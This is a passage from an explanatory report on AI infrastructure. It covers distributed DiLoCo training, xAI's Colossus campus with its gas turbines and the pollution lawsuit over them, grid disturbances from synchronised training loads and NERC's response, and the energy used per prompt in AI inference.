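The other approach is to exchange less data. In 2023 Google researchers introduced DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters and trains alone on its own text for H steps.
2. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with.
3. The sites average these differences and treat the average as a gradient, with which a second optimiser updates the shared model.
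4. Every site continues from the updated model.

This cuts total traffic by a factor of H. In the original experiments, H could be as high as 500 with only a small loss of quality, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). But the sites still send everything at once and wait for one another. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, sends the model in fragments while training continues, and can send each value in 4 bits.

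Decoupled DiLoCo, from April 2026, also removes the need for groups of chips to wait for one another. Each group, called a learner, trains at its own pace, and a separate program on ordinary CPUs merges the updates that have arrived. The program needs an update from only one learner to proceed, but it waits briefly for others and gives more weight to learners that have processed more text. A learner that has been out of the run for a long time copies the current state from a healthy one. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the sites' models differ slightly after each exchange instead of making them identical.

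*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* estimates the bandwidth needed to keep the chips busy 95% of the time when training a 5-billion-parameter model across eight sites with one-second steps. Ordinary training needs 198 gigabits a second, while Decoupled DiLoCo needs 3.3, or 0.84 with 4-bit values.

The paper also simulates training on 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, compared with once every 5.8 years for the chips used to train Llama 3. With eight learners, goodput was 88%. *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a summary on Google DeepMind's website (Douillard, 2026), compares this with 27% for conventional training. However, that baseline lacks elasticity, which Google already used for Gemini 2.5. With elasticity, conventional training reaches 58%.

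The table shows average benchmark scores without simulated failures. The Decoupled DiLoCo runs used eight learners.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Text: ordinary | Text: Decoupled | Images: ordinary | Images: Decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |
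| 5 billion | 1 trillion | 70.1 | 69.8 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| 2 billion | 1.3 trillion | 64.5 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

Google concludes that quality is equal. Epoch AI, citing another study, says that with the older, synchronous DiLoCo, going from one node to eight reduces quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. The benchmarks above may be too coarse to show a loss of that size. For the 2-billion-parameter model, ten times as much text raised the ordinary text score from 55.1 to 61.8, so a factor of 1.5 would add only about one point. Two of the ten differences in the table are larger than that, both in image scores and in opposite directions.

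Compression has a clearer limit. In Google's test, 4-bit values raised the loss by 0.09%, but 2-bit values raised it by 32%. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated the fibre link and found that a tiny model needed 5 bits per value and could miss 2% of exchanges, while telecom links are designed to work 99.999% of the time. However, the few bits that encode each block's shared scale factor must arrive intact. An error rate of one in a million in those factors ended a run with a 70-million-parameter language model. No one has yet measured how much precision a large model needs late in training.

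### The largest runs so far

The largest known multi-site runs used ordinary synchronous training. Gemini 2.5 used several pods of 8,960 chips, so at least 17,920 chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) also classes OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as a model that one company trained across many sites. The largest long-distance run for which the distance is known is a 2025 NVIDIA test, which trained a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

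Runs that synchronise less often are far smaller. Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Douillard reports that this was more than 20 times as fast as conventional training, but the research paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived" because nobody had reserved the bandwidth the conventional method needs. Training the 5-billion-parameter model in the table on a trillion tokens took about 3×10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of Llama 3's total.

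Independent groups have also trained models over the public internet. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest such runs completed had used 6×10^22 to 6×10^23 operations, about a thousandth of the compute used in frontier runs. The Templar network was then training Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, which its developers described in a 2026 paper.

### Does this lift the power limit of a single site?

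Epoch AI argues that a shortage of very large sites is unlikely to slow AI much, because companies can split training across many smaller ones. It says that several hundred megawatts in each of many places is easier to find than 10 gigawatts in one, and that utilities prefer smaller contracts because they lose less if an AI company goes bankrupt. Companies are already investing in links between sites. Microsoft has signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres, according to the analyst Dylan Patel, quoted in Transformer. That is far more than Epoch AI's $410 million, although the deals presumably cover other traffic too. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks that join clusters across regions.

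Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus where they can get one. Long links between sites add points of failure, and the fibre needs permits in many places. A single campus can also run any training method, including future ones that might need far more communication. Companies still plan several multi-gigawatt sites by 2030, according to Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*.

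Google has trained at least two generations of Gemini across several sites, which is good evidence that a company with its own fibre can split a training run this way. The evidence is much weaker for dozens of sites across half a continent, because it depends on an extrapolated batch size or on methods that nobody is known to have tried on a frontier model. However many sites it uses, the company still needs the full 10 gigawatts.

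Training over the internet avoids even that problem because volunteers supply the power, but they would have to pool enough chips. Epoch AI thinks such networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, but does not expect them to catch up with the frontier this decade. Whether they catch up matters for regulation because many proposals for monitoring AI assume that frontier training needs large data centres, which governments can find.

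## xAI's Colossus: supplying hundreds of megawatts to one site

Elon Musk's company xAI has packed as many chips as possible into one campus in Memphis, Tennessee, whereas Google spread its Gemini training runs over several data centres. xAI installed the chips faster than the local grid could supply power, so it built its own gas-fired generation, which led to a dispute over air pollution.

### From a converted factory to 1.3 gigawatts

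xAI started in 2024 with a converted factory, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories*. The site is in Boxtown, a neighbourhood that freed slaves established in 1863, as Cardoso Llach recounts in *The Mississippi Colossus* (2025). gentic.news' *Colossus 1 & 2* puts the time to get the first 100,000 GPUs running at 122 days. By March 2025 Colossus had grown to 200,000 chips and about 300 megawatts, and Pilz and colleagues put the cost of its hardware at $7 billion.

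The grid did not keep up with the site's demand for power. According to a May 2025 utility document cited by Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, the site was receiving 150 megawatts and had asked for another 150. Satellite images suggest that the utility has since finished the second substation.

By then xAI had begun a second, much larger data centre nearby. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) reconstructs its growth from satellite images, cooling equipment and company filings. The chip counts below come from the filings, and IT power is the power that reaches the computing equipment.

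| | Chips | IT power (megawatts) | Capital cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 110,000 | 239 | 9.1 |
| April 2026 | 220,000 | 490 | 18.6 |
| June 2026 | at least 440,000 | 946 | 35.8 |
| Early 2027 (projected) | – | 1,531 | 58.0 |

Between October and June the site added about 3 megawatts a day, enough to power another El Capitan every ten days. The research firm SemiAnalysis says xAI built in six months what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months. xAI is now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Anthropic and the coding company Cursor also use Colossus 2.

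*Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) cites Epoch AI figures of 1.29 gigawatts of IT power, 670,000 chips and $48.7 billion for the whole Memphis campus. These figures put the campus among the largest AI sites of late 2026. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* lists Amazon's New Carlisle and Microsoft's Fairwater in the same gigawatt class.

An exact ranking of campuses by power would mean little because published figures measure different things. SpaceX's filing gives the first stage of Colossus 2 as 210 megawatts of "compute power", while Epoch AI gives 239 megawatts of IT power for the same stage. Neither figure includes cooling. At a PUE of 1.1, a campus with 1.29 gigawatts of IT power draws about 1.42 gigawatts in total. The order of two campuses within 10 or 20% of each other could change depending on what their owners count. With capacity growing by 3 megawatts a day, any ranking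 is also soon out of date.

Memphis is only part of the company's plans. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, count 3.6 gigawatts under construction across SpaceX's sites and report a company target of about 13 gigawatts for 2027.

### Why a grid connection takes years

A large customer cannot simply plug in. The usual steps are:

1. The grid operator simulates the new load and checks that lines, transformers and voltages stay within their limits, even when a line or power plant fails.
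2. The utility orders transformers and builds a substation, which lowers the voltage of the transmission line to one the site can use.
3. If nearby lines or power plants lack spare capacity, someone has to build more. A new line needs permits and land along its whole route.
4. The utility and the customer test the connection before the site may draw full power.

Grid connection studies alone can take a long time. In November 2026, PJM Interconnection, which runs the largest US regional grid, proposed a reform to study large loads and new power plants together in a single review, which would still take a year (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). For JUPITER, permits and construction for a transformer took about two years, even though JUPITER needs only about a twentieth of the power of Colossus in March 2025.

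A gigawatt also requires a very high voltage. In the three-phase system that grids use:

current = power ÷ (√3 × voltage)

Delivering a gigawatt requires about 42,000 amperes at 13.8 kilovolts, a common voltage for the utility supply of a data centre, but only about 1,150 amperes at 500 kilovolts. The heat lost in a wire rises with the square of the current, so only the transmission network can deliver this much power, and few places on it have a gigawatt of spare capacity.

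In Memphis, finding enough power was harder than building a substation. The first substation, for 150 megawatts, took 97 days, according to gentic.news. The head of the city's utility told Fortune (2025) that it was dealing with "the physical realities of what our utility system can provide". The 300 megawatts Colossus needed in March 2025 were already about 15% of the whole city's peak demand of around two gigawatts.

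Waiting for the grid would have been very expensive. The $35.8 billion cost of Colossus 2 comes to about $20 million a day over five years, a typical life for a GPU. Its electricity costs about $2.3 million a day at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The true gap is somewhat smaller, since buildings and power equipment last longer than chips. Even if gas-turbine power cost twice as much as grid power, xAI would lose far less by paying for it than by leaving the chips idle. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), a technical and economic analysis, reaches the same conclusion for the United States in general.

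### Gas turbines and batteries

xAI therefore generated its own power. Mobile generators ran the first stage of Colossus from September 2024, and gas turbines followed. For Colossus 2, the company bought a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* describes seven turbines there with about 245 megawatts, six miles from the data centre. Measured AI now puts the plant at 1.2 gigawatts and says that two of the campus's three buildings run on it without any grid connection.

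A data centre without a grid connection needs spare turbines to cover breakdowns and maintenance. It also needs equipment that responds faster than a turbine, since even a fast gas turbine can change its output by only 10 to 20 megawatts a minute. Epoch AI's satellite images show a battery facility at Colossus 2 by September 2025, before the first chips began operating.

SpaceX is connecting Colossus 2 to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federally owned utility that supplies Memphis, according to a post by Musk of 29 November 2026 quoted in *SpaceX's Colossus 2 Is Plugging Into the TVA Grid* (Faisal, 2026). The 500-kilovolt connection should provide almost a gigawatt.

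Land clearing for Colossus 2 began in February 2025, and the first 110,000 chips were running less than eight months later. The large grid connection came at least 21 months after land clearing began. By this rough measure, the on-site turbines gave xAI a head start of at least 13 months. Musk calls the TVA supply "additional", so the turbines will probably stay.

### The dispute over permits and air pollution

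xAI ran far more gas turbines in Memphis than it later had permits for. Aerial photographs showed 35 at the peak, according to Cleanview. Tom's Hardware's *xAI's new gas turbine facility gets halfway* reports that Shelby County permitted 15 in July 2025, after months of argument with environmental groups.

The legal fight now centres on Southaven, Mississippi. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI and a subsidiary under the Clean Air Act over gas turbines there. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) sets out both sides.

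The NAACP says the companies installed turbines without air permits between August and December 2025. By April there were at least 27, with a capacity of at least 495 megawatts. According to the complaint, they could emit roughly 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. The NAACP wants the court to order pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

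xAI's defence is that it had official assurance. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that the turbines needed no permits, because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. xAI also argued that the law allowing citizen groups to bring such suits is unconstitutional.

The number of turbines kept growing. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, bases the figure of 59 on the regulator's emails and adds that about 94% of the Tennessee residents within five miles of the site are Black. Tom's Hardware later reported, in *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, alleged emissions of over 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year. The nitrogen oxides figure is three times the one in the complaint, perhaps because it covers the additional turbines.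 Both estimates are allegations about what the plant could emit, not measurements of the air people breathe.

The federal government has taken xAI's side in a pollution case against the company. On 19 October 2026, the court refused a Justice Department bid to end the case. Five days later, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) reported that the department had filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the suit.

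On 30 October Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the case. She accepted that the regulator had told xAI its view, but held that this did not bind the court and that the plant is not a "mobile source" under the federal rules. She also rejected the constitutional argument. The suit continues, and the court has not yet imposed any penalty or ordered any controls. Akers reports in *Nashville attorney among representation in lawsuit involving Memphis xAI data center* that neighbours of the Memphis site have filed a separate class action.

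The penalties are unlikely to deter a company in xAI's position. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as one violation a day, the maximum would be about $3.4 million a day. Colossus 2 had $18.6 billion of equipment in April 2026, or about $10 million a day spread over five years. An order to install pollution controls or shut down turbines would matter more. Faisal reports that Mississippi has approved 41 turbines at Southaven. Those permits may settle whether xAI can legally run turbines there in future, but they would not excuse its operation of turbines in earlier months.

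### Why the load rises and falls within seconds

The site's power also has to follow the rhythm of training. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, describe how each training step moves the load:

1. During the forward and backward passes, the GPUs calculate at full speed and draw close to their rated power.
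2. When the calculations end, the GPUs exchange gradients. Most of their circuits have nothing to do, and power falls close to the idle level.
3. When the exchange is complete, all GPUs start the next step together and power jumps back up.

Jobs that overlap more of their communication with calculation have smaller dips in power draw, but most large jobs still spend some time waiting at the end of each step. Checkpoints and failures cause longer dips.

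An ordinary data centre runs millions of small, unrelated tasks, whose ups and downs largely cancel out. In synchronous training they add up:

swing of n independent chips ≈ √n × swing of one chip

swing of n synchronised chips = n × swing of one chip

The power draw of an H100 rated at 700 watts can drop by 80%, or 560 watts, almost instantly. Across 100,000 chips, the typical swing would be about 0.2 megawatts if they ran independently, but 56 megawatts if they were synchronised. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a job on 50,000 GPUs whose power draw falls from 35 to 7 megawatts each time the chips communicate.

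Power plants cannot follow such rapid swings in demand. NVIDIA says they need one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise. When supply and demand differ, the grid's frequency drifts away from 60 hertz, and its voltage can drift too. A large grid has enough spinning machinery to absorb a brief swing of 28 megawatts, but a small or isolated one may not. This is a particular concern for buildings that run only on their own turbines.

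Repetition can make a modest swing dangerous, in the way that small, well-timed pushes build up the motion of a child's swing. In power readings from a large training job, Choukse and colleagues found most of the variation between 0.2 and 3 hertz, so one swing every third of a second to every five seconds. Parts of the power system have natural frequencies in or near that range:

- Below 1 hertz, distant parts of a grid can oscillate against each other over long transmission lines.
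- Between 1 and 2.5 hertz, neighbouring power plants, or units within one plant, can do the same.
- From about 7 hertz upwards, the long shafts of steam turbines can twist back and forth, and prolonged twisting can crack them.

The first two risks follow directly from the measurements. The risk to turbine shafts follows less directly, because most of the measured variation is below 7 hertz. But a load that switches sharply on and off also contains weaker oscillations at multiples of its basic frequency. For example, a perfect square wave at 2 hertz has a 10-hertz component that is a fifth as strong as its 2-hertz component.

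In January 2019, the output of a faulty power plant in Florida swung by about 200 megawatts, and the oscillation spread through the grid until operators took the unit out of service. Jensen and colleagues write that a load caused the event and that it damaged generators hundreds of miles away. Choukse and colleagues, whose account is more detailed, blame the power plant and say that it caused no serious disruption. If one job used all 200,000 chips Colossus had in March 2025, an 80% drop in GPU power would be 112 megawatts, more than half the size of the Florida swing. The campus has since more than tripled its number of chips.

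### What it costs to smooth the load

The simplest remedy is to keep the chips busy. Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly that monitors each GPU and runs meaningless matrix multiplications whenever activity drops. Firefly has to react within milliseconds, but the GPU's most reliable activity counters update only every 100 milliseconds, which is too slow for a 20-hertz oscillation. It therefore relies on faster readings, which take a considerable number of CPU cores to process. Firefly slowed training by less than 5%. The extra multiplications also waste energy, and a fault in them can crash the training job. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a similar method, which Oracle chose because it was quick to deploy on existing machines.

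NVIDIA's GB200 chip has built-in controls that let an operator set how fast its power draw may rise and fall, the minimum it draws even when it has no work, and how long it holds that minimum. In a simulation based on the measured job, a minimum of 90% of rated power increased energy use by 10.5%. For the hypothetical 104-gigawatt-hour training run in the first section, that would add about 11 gigawatt-hours, or $1.1 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

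Even this setting leaves swings of at least 20% of rated power, because the chip can briefly exceed its rating by 10%. If a utility allows a 100-megawatt job to vary by only 10 megawatts, the chip's limits alone cannot keep it within that range. The feature also wears out. Oracle estimates that it lasts one to two years, depending on use, while Choukse and colleagues call its expected life reasonable compared with the five years a GPU typically lasts. Both may be right for different settings, since more smoothing causes more wear.

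Batteries waste much less, because they store the surplus and return it. NVIDIA's newer GB300 racks contain capacitors, but these cover dips of only about 60 milliseconds. EasyRider, a prototype from Stanford, puts a filter and a battery between the rack and the rest of the building. When the rack's power suddenly drops by ΔP, the battery absorbs the difference at first and then less and less:

battery power after t seconds = ΔP × e^(−βt)

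energy the battery absorbs = ΔP ÷ β

Here β sets how quickly the grid's share may change. The prototype uses 0.1 per second, so the grid sees a change spread over about 30 seconds. For a 300-megawatt site whose load falls by 80%:

240 megawatts ÷ 0.1 per second = 2,400 megajoules, or 0.67 megawatt-hours

A battery that could supply 240 megawatts for an hour would hold 360 times as much energy. Smoothing therefore needs batteries that deliver a lot of power, but only for seconds.

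With the prototype's setting, the load would still change too fast for a site that runs on its own turbines. It would at first change by 24 megawatts a second, which is more than a fast gas turbine can change its output in a minute. At β = 0.01, the load would change by 144 megawatts a minute, which 7 to 15 such turbines could follow together. The battery would then have to absorb a still modest 6.7 megawatt-hours.

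Jensen and colleagues estimate that the parts for EasyRider cost $0.35 per watt. For 300 megawatts, that is $105 million, or 1.5% of what Colossus's hardware cost in March 2025. In their test, EasyRider used 19% less energy than filler computation, but these are early results. The prototype handles 10 kilowatts, less than a tenth of a modern AI rack, and the energy comparison used an old server with two GPUs.

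A large battery at the site's entrance, as at Colossus 2, protects the grid but leaves the equipment inside exposed to power swings. If it fails, the whole site's swings reach the grid, whereas a failed rack battery affects only one rack. Choukse and colleagues recommend using rack batteries for the regular swings and limits in the chip for starts and stops, which are rare but would need much more storage.

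The remaining option is to change the training method so that the chips no longer pause together. Decoupled DiLoCo, for example, lets groups of chips work at their own pace, which should spread out their dips in power use. However, its reported tests measured failures and bandwidth rather than power.

### What the grid authorities have found and required

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability rules for the grids of the United States and much of Canada. It became concerned about data centres mainly because they can suddenly stop drawing power from the grid. When a fault on a power line makes the voltage dip, protection equipment may switch data centres to backup power within moments. Generation then exceeds demand by thousands of megawatts, and the grid's frequency rises.

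In July 2024 a fault in Northern Virginia caused 1.5 gigawatts of data centres to disconnect at once. According to Jensen and colleagues, Texas's grid operator calculated that suddenly losing 2.0 to 2.6 gigawatts of demand could destabilise the whole state's grid. Developments Today's *Grid planners are confronting a new reliability risk from very large loads* reports a series of events in the eastern and Texas grids in which customer demand fell by 1 gigawatt or more. A single gigawatt campus could now cause such an event. NERC (2026) says that planning studies had not predicted these losses.

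NERC first issued recommendations, in September 2025. The replies showed that utilities generally lacked adequate procedures for such customers. On 4 May 2026 it issued its highest level of alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), with seven "essential actions" for utilities and grid operators. They should:

- collect detailed data from each site, including its fastest rise and fall in power and whether it does training or inference
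- study how much load an area can take, and what happens if that load suddenly vanishes
- review a site again when it grows or changes its use, for example from cryptocurrency mining to AI training
- test new sites before full operation, if possible with the voltage 10% above and below normal
- work with owners so that data centres stay connected through ordinary faults
- install recorders that capture how a site behaves during a disturbance
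- set up direct communication with the site's operators.

Utilities had to report by August on what they had done, but according to the alert, the actions are not mandatory and there is no penalty for not taking them. The alert was addressed to utilities, not data centres.

On 16 July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards, ordered NERC to submit binding standards for computing loads by the end of the year (*Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)*, 2026). NERC has drafted three new standards, covering connection studies and modelling data; operating data and communication; and protection and the monitoring of disturbances (NERC, 2026).

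An early draft of the registration rules covered sites from 20 megawatts. In August, NERC raised the threshold to 50 megawatts and split the duties between a site's owner and its operator (Ampyx Cyber, *NERC Computational Load Registration*). The standards passed their final industry ballot in October. They would apply to sites of 50 megawatts or more with a connection of at least 100 kilovolts (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*), and FERC still has to approve it.

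El Capitan and JUPITER draw too little power to reach the threshold on their own. Colossus 2 would be far above it once the 500-kilovolt connection is in use. While its buildings run only on their own turbines, the rules probably do not apply to them, because a sudden drop in their power draw disturbs only xAI's own power plant.

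## Energy per prompt: running trained models at Google and Argonne

Sites like Colossus also run trained models for users, which loads the chips differently from training. In 2025 Google reported that a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant takes 0.24 watt-hours, about what a television uses in nine seconds. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of such estimates, lists 33 for a short chatbot answer, ranging from 0.03 to 3.3 watt-hours. Model size explains part of this range. Much of the rest depends on how many requests a server handles at once and which equipment the estimate includes.

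### Reading the prompt and producing the answer

A language model answers a request in two stages:

1. In prefill, the chips process all the tokens of the prompt in parallel. They can use each parameter they load for many tokens, so the speed of their arithmetic usually sets the pace.
2. In decoding, the model produces the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. For every new token, the chips read the parameters again, along with stored results for all earlier tokens (the KV cache). Here memory bandwidth usually sets the pace.

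Take a model with 70 billion parameters of two bytes each, on a server with eight H100 GPUs. Reading its 140 gigabytes at the GPUs' combined 27 terabytes a second takes about 5 milliseconds, so a single request can get at most about 190 tokens a second. The arithmetic for one token, roughly two operations per parameter, would take only 18 microseconds at peak speed. The arithmetic units therefore have nothing to do more than 99% of the time. (For the same reason, the 578 tokens a second that Chinese media reported for LineShine mostly reflect its memory bandwidth, as Lockwood notes in *ISC'26 recap* (2026).)

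### From watts to joules per token

energy per token = server power ÷ tokens per second

*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) tested a model of this size on such a server. With one request at a time, the GPUs drew 3.2 kilowatts and used 33 joules per token, which implies 97 tokens a second, about half the ceiling above. Across the seven set-ups tested at both loads, full load raised output 11-fold on average but power only 1.5-fold. The second column applies those averages to the 70-billion-parameter model.

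| | One request at a time | Full load |
|---|---|---|
| GPU power | 3.2 kilowatts | 4.8 kilowatts |
| Tokens per second | 97 | 1,070 |
| Energy per token | 33 joules | 4.5 joules |
| Energy for a 300-token answer | 2.8 watt-hours | 0.4 watt-hours |

Batching, or handling many requests together, saves energy because each reading of the parameters serves every request in the batch. It also spreads the GPU's power draw, which is substantial even when the GPU is doing little, over more requests. In the Microsoft study *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) say that an early estimate of about 3 watt-hours per ChatGPT request assumed no batching. Their own median for a large model on busy servers is 0.31 watt-hours per request.

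The savings shrink as batches grow. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model on NVIDIA's newer B200 chip used 0.209 joules per token with 128 requests at once and 0.151 with 512, so quadrupling the batch size cut energy per token by only 28%. Larger batches also make each user wait longer for every token, and each request needs memory for its own KV cache.

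### Other ways to save energy

Speculative decoding uses the idle arithmetic units. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, much as it processes a prompt. The large model keeps the drafted tokens up to the first mistake, so reading the parameters once can yield several tokens. Oviedo and colleagues cite speed-ups of two to three times, though the gain should be smaller on a server whose large batches already keep the arithmetic units busy.

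Operators can also run the two stages on separate machines. When the stages share GPUs, a long new prompt can delay answers already being generated. Separating them lets operators choose a suitable batch size and type of chip for each stage, but the machines then have to transfer the KV cache between them. Oviedo and colleagues put the gain in throughput at 1.4 to 2.3 times. Some schedulers also run chips at high clock speeds during prefill and lower their voltage during decoding. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* reports that this combination cuts the carbon emissions of inference by more than 25%.

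Sparse models, such as Beam, use only some of their parameters for each token. Chung and colleagues found that a sparse model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, used 3.6 times less energy per token than an ordinary model with 32 billion. The saving is well below the roughly tenfold difference in active parameters, partly because all the parameters still take up memory. A sparse model with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active, used more energy than the ordinary model because it needed more GPUs.

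Lower precision helps too, but only on busy servers. Yang and Armour found that FP8 used about a quarter less energy than BF16 with no measurable loss of quality. But Chung and colleagues found that FP8 used more energy in all seven of their comparisons with batches of 8 to 16 requests, because converting the numbers takes extra work.

### What Google counted

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured power at the machines that serve the Gemini app, including those running the small models that sort and route requests. They added the power overhead of the buildings and divided the total by the number of prompts:

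energy per prompt = sum over all machines of (power × time × PUE) ÷ number of prompts

For the median text prompt in May 2025, the result was 0.24 watt-hours.

| Part | Watt-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips at work | 0.14 | 58% |
| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle machines held in reserve | 0.02 | 10% |
| Cooling and power conversion | 0.02 | 8% |

Counting only the active AI chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres would have given 0.10. The full figure still excludes training, data storage, users' devices and the networks that carry the prompts.

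Other estimates support the result. Bahi finds five estimates for the default model of a large chatbot, or something comparable, all between 0.24 and 0.42 watt-hours per prompt. One is the 0.34 watt-hours that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave for ChatGPT without explaining the method.

Google also reports that the energy used by the median prompt fell by a factor of 33 in a year. Better models account for a factor of 23, and fuller use of machines for a further factor of 1.4. The median prompt in May 2024 would therefore have used about 8 watt-hours. This is more than twice the early estimate for ChatGPT, so that estimate may have been less exaggerated for its time than it now looks.

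### Why the median is not enough

Google ranks its models, rather than individual prompts, by average energy per prompt. Its median is the average for the model that served the middle prompt. If Google moved just over half of all prompts from a large model to a small one, the median would fall to the small model's average, however much energy the remaining prompts used. Such a shift may explain some of the 33-fold fall, but Google has not published how prompts divide between models.

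Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small share of prompts, with long outputs or on underused models, takes a disproportionate amount of energy, so a mean would describe few users well. But a company's total consumption is the mean times the number of prompts, and the mean can be much higher than the median. In Oviedo and colleagues' simulation, the median query takes 0.31 watt-hours, but serving a billion queries takes 0.73 gigawatt-hours, or 0.73 watt-hours each. Part of the difference comes from a 31% allowance for uneven demand, spare machines and networking, and the rest comes from long answers.

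The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather similarly objects in The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* that the small figures for individual prompts seem hard to reconcile with the industry's enormous total energy use. Google's figure also covers only text prompts, not images or video.

Google's carbon figure of 0.03 grams per prompt includes a credit for the clean electricity the company buys, which lowers its emissions from 345 to 94 grams per kilowatt-hour. Without that credit, the emissions from electricity would be 3.7 times as high.

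### Reasoning models and agents

Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer. In an example from *Where Should Agents Live?* (2026), Microsoft's Phi-4 model produced 378 tokens on a task, while its reasoning version produced 6,780.

Energy can rise faster than the number of tokens, because long answers fill the memory with KV cache and fewer requests fit in a batch. One B200 running the 32-billion-parameter model could handle 512 conversations at once but only 128 reasoning problems. A reasoning answer had 11 times as many tokens as a conversational one and took 23 times as much energy. Across all the models Chung and colleagues tested, the energy ratio averaged 25.

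Yang and Armour report a much smaller ratio, 3.7, because they gave each model the same questions with reasoning switched on and off, whereas Chung and colleagues compared hard science problems with ordinary conversation. Yang and Armour's ratio therefore measures the extra energy used by reasoning itself. The higher ratio also includes the effect of harder questions, so it is closer to what happens when people start giving models harder work. Reasoning raised the median test score by 4.5 points out of 100, but eight of the 44 pairs did worse with it, at least partly because long answers hit the output limit.

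Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a reasoning answer of about 5,000 tokens uses 3.9 watt-hours. Their estimate is probably too low for very long answers, since they assume that servers maintain their speed throughout. In Yang and Armour's tests, each of the last tokens in a very long answer took two to five times as much energy as each of the first 8,000. Bahi's reference value is 4.7 watt-hours, with a range from 1.1 to 34, and nine of the ten estimates behind it come from one study.

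Agents use more again, because they call the model many times for one task and it rereads a growing context each time. For coding agents, Couch's *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (2026) is the source of three factors that Bahi lists: 1,950 watt-hours per million output tokens, 390 per million new input tokens and 39 per million tokens reread from the cache. Consider a task with 50 calls and an average context of 40,000 tokens (all the token counts here are illustrative):

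- Rereading: 2 million tokens × 39 watt-hours per million = 78 watt-hours
- Output: 20,000 tokens × 1,950 per million = 39 watt-hours
- New input: 60,000 tokens × 390 per million = 23 watt-hours
- Total: 140 watt-hours, or nearly 600 median Gemini prompts

No company discloses how much energy rereading takes. Hausfather varies it between 1% and 25% of the energy of new input, which would put this total between 70 and 257 watt-hours. Bahi estimates that one delegated task uses 150 watt-hours, with a range of 60 to 290. This estimate rests on a single source, so it is a rough guide at best.

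By Bahi's calculation, a billion short chat answers a day draw about 14 megawatts on average, slightly less than JUPITER during HPL. If a billion people each gave an agent ten tasks a day, the load would be about 63 gigawatts, close to what all the world's data centres are likely to average in 2026. Bahi offers this as an illustration, not a forecast, and efficiency is still improving quickly. Oviedo and colleagues expect known improvements to cut the energy per query 8- to 20-fold, although they concede that people may make more queries as a result.

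### Live answers from a queue at Argonne

Public centres have a different problem because their schedulers hold jobs in a queue until enough nodes are free. This suits a simulation that runs for days but not a researcher waiting for a chatbot to reply. *FIRST* (Tanikanti, Côté and colleagues, 2025) describes how Argonne addressed this on Sophia, a cluster of 24 nodes with eight older NVIDIA A100 GPUs each. Researchers can use the cluster with data that must not leave the laboratory and with Argonne's own models, such as AuroraGPT.

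1. A gateway outside the cluster checks the user's identity and forwards the request.
2. If a node already has the model in memory (a "hot" node), it starts on the answer straight away.
3. Otherwise the software submits an ordinary job to the scheduler. The request waits for free GPUs and then for the model to load, which takes longest for models that need several nodes.
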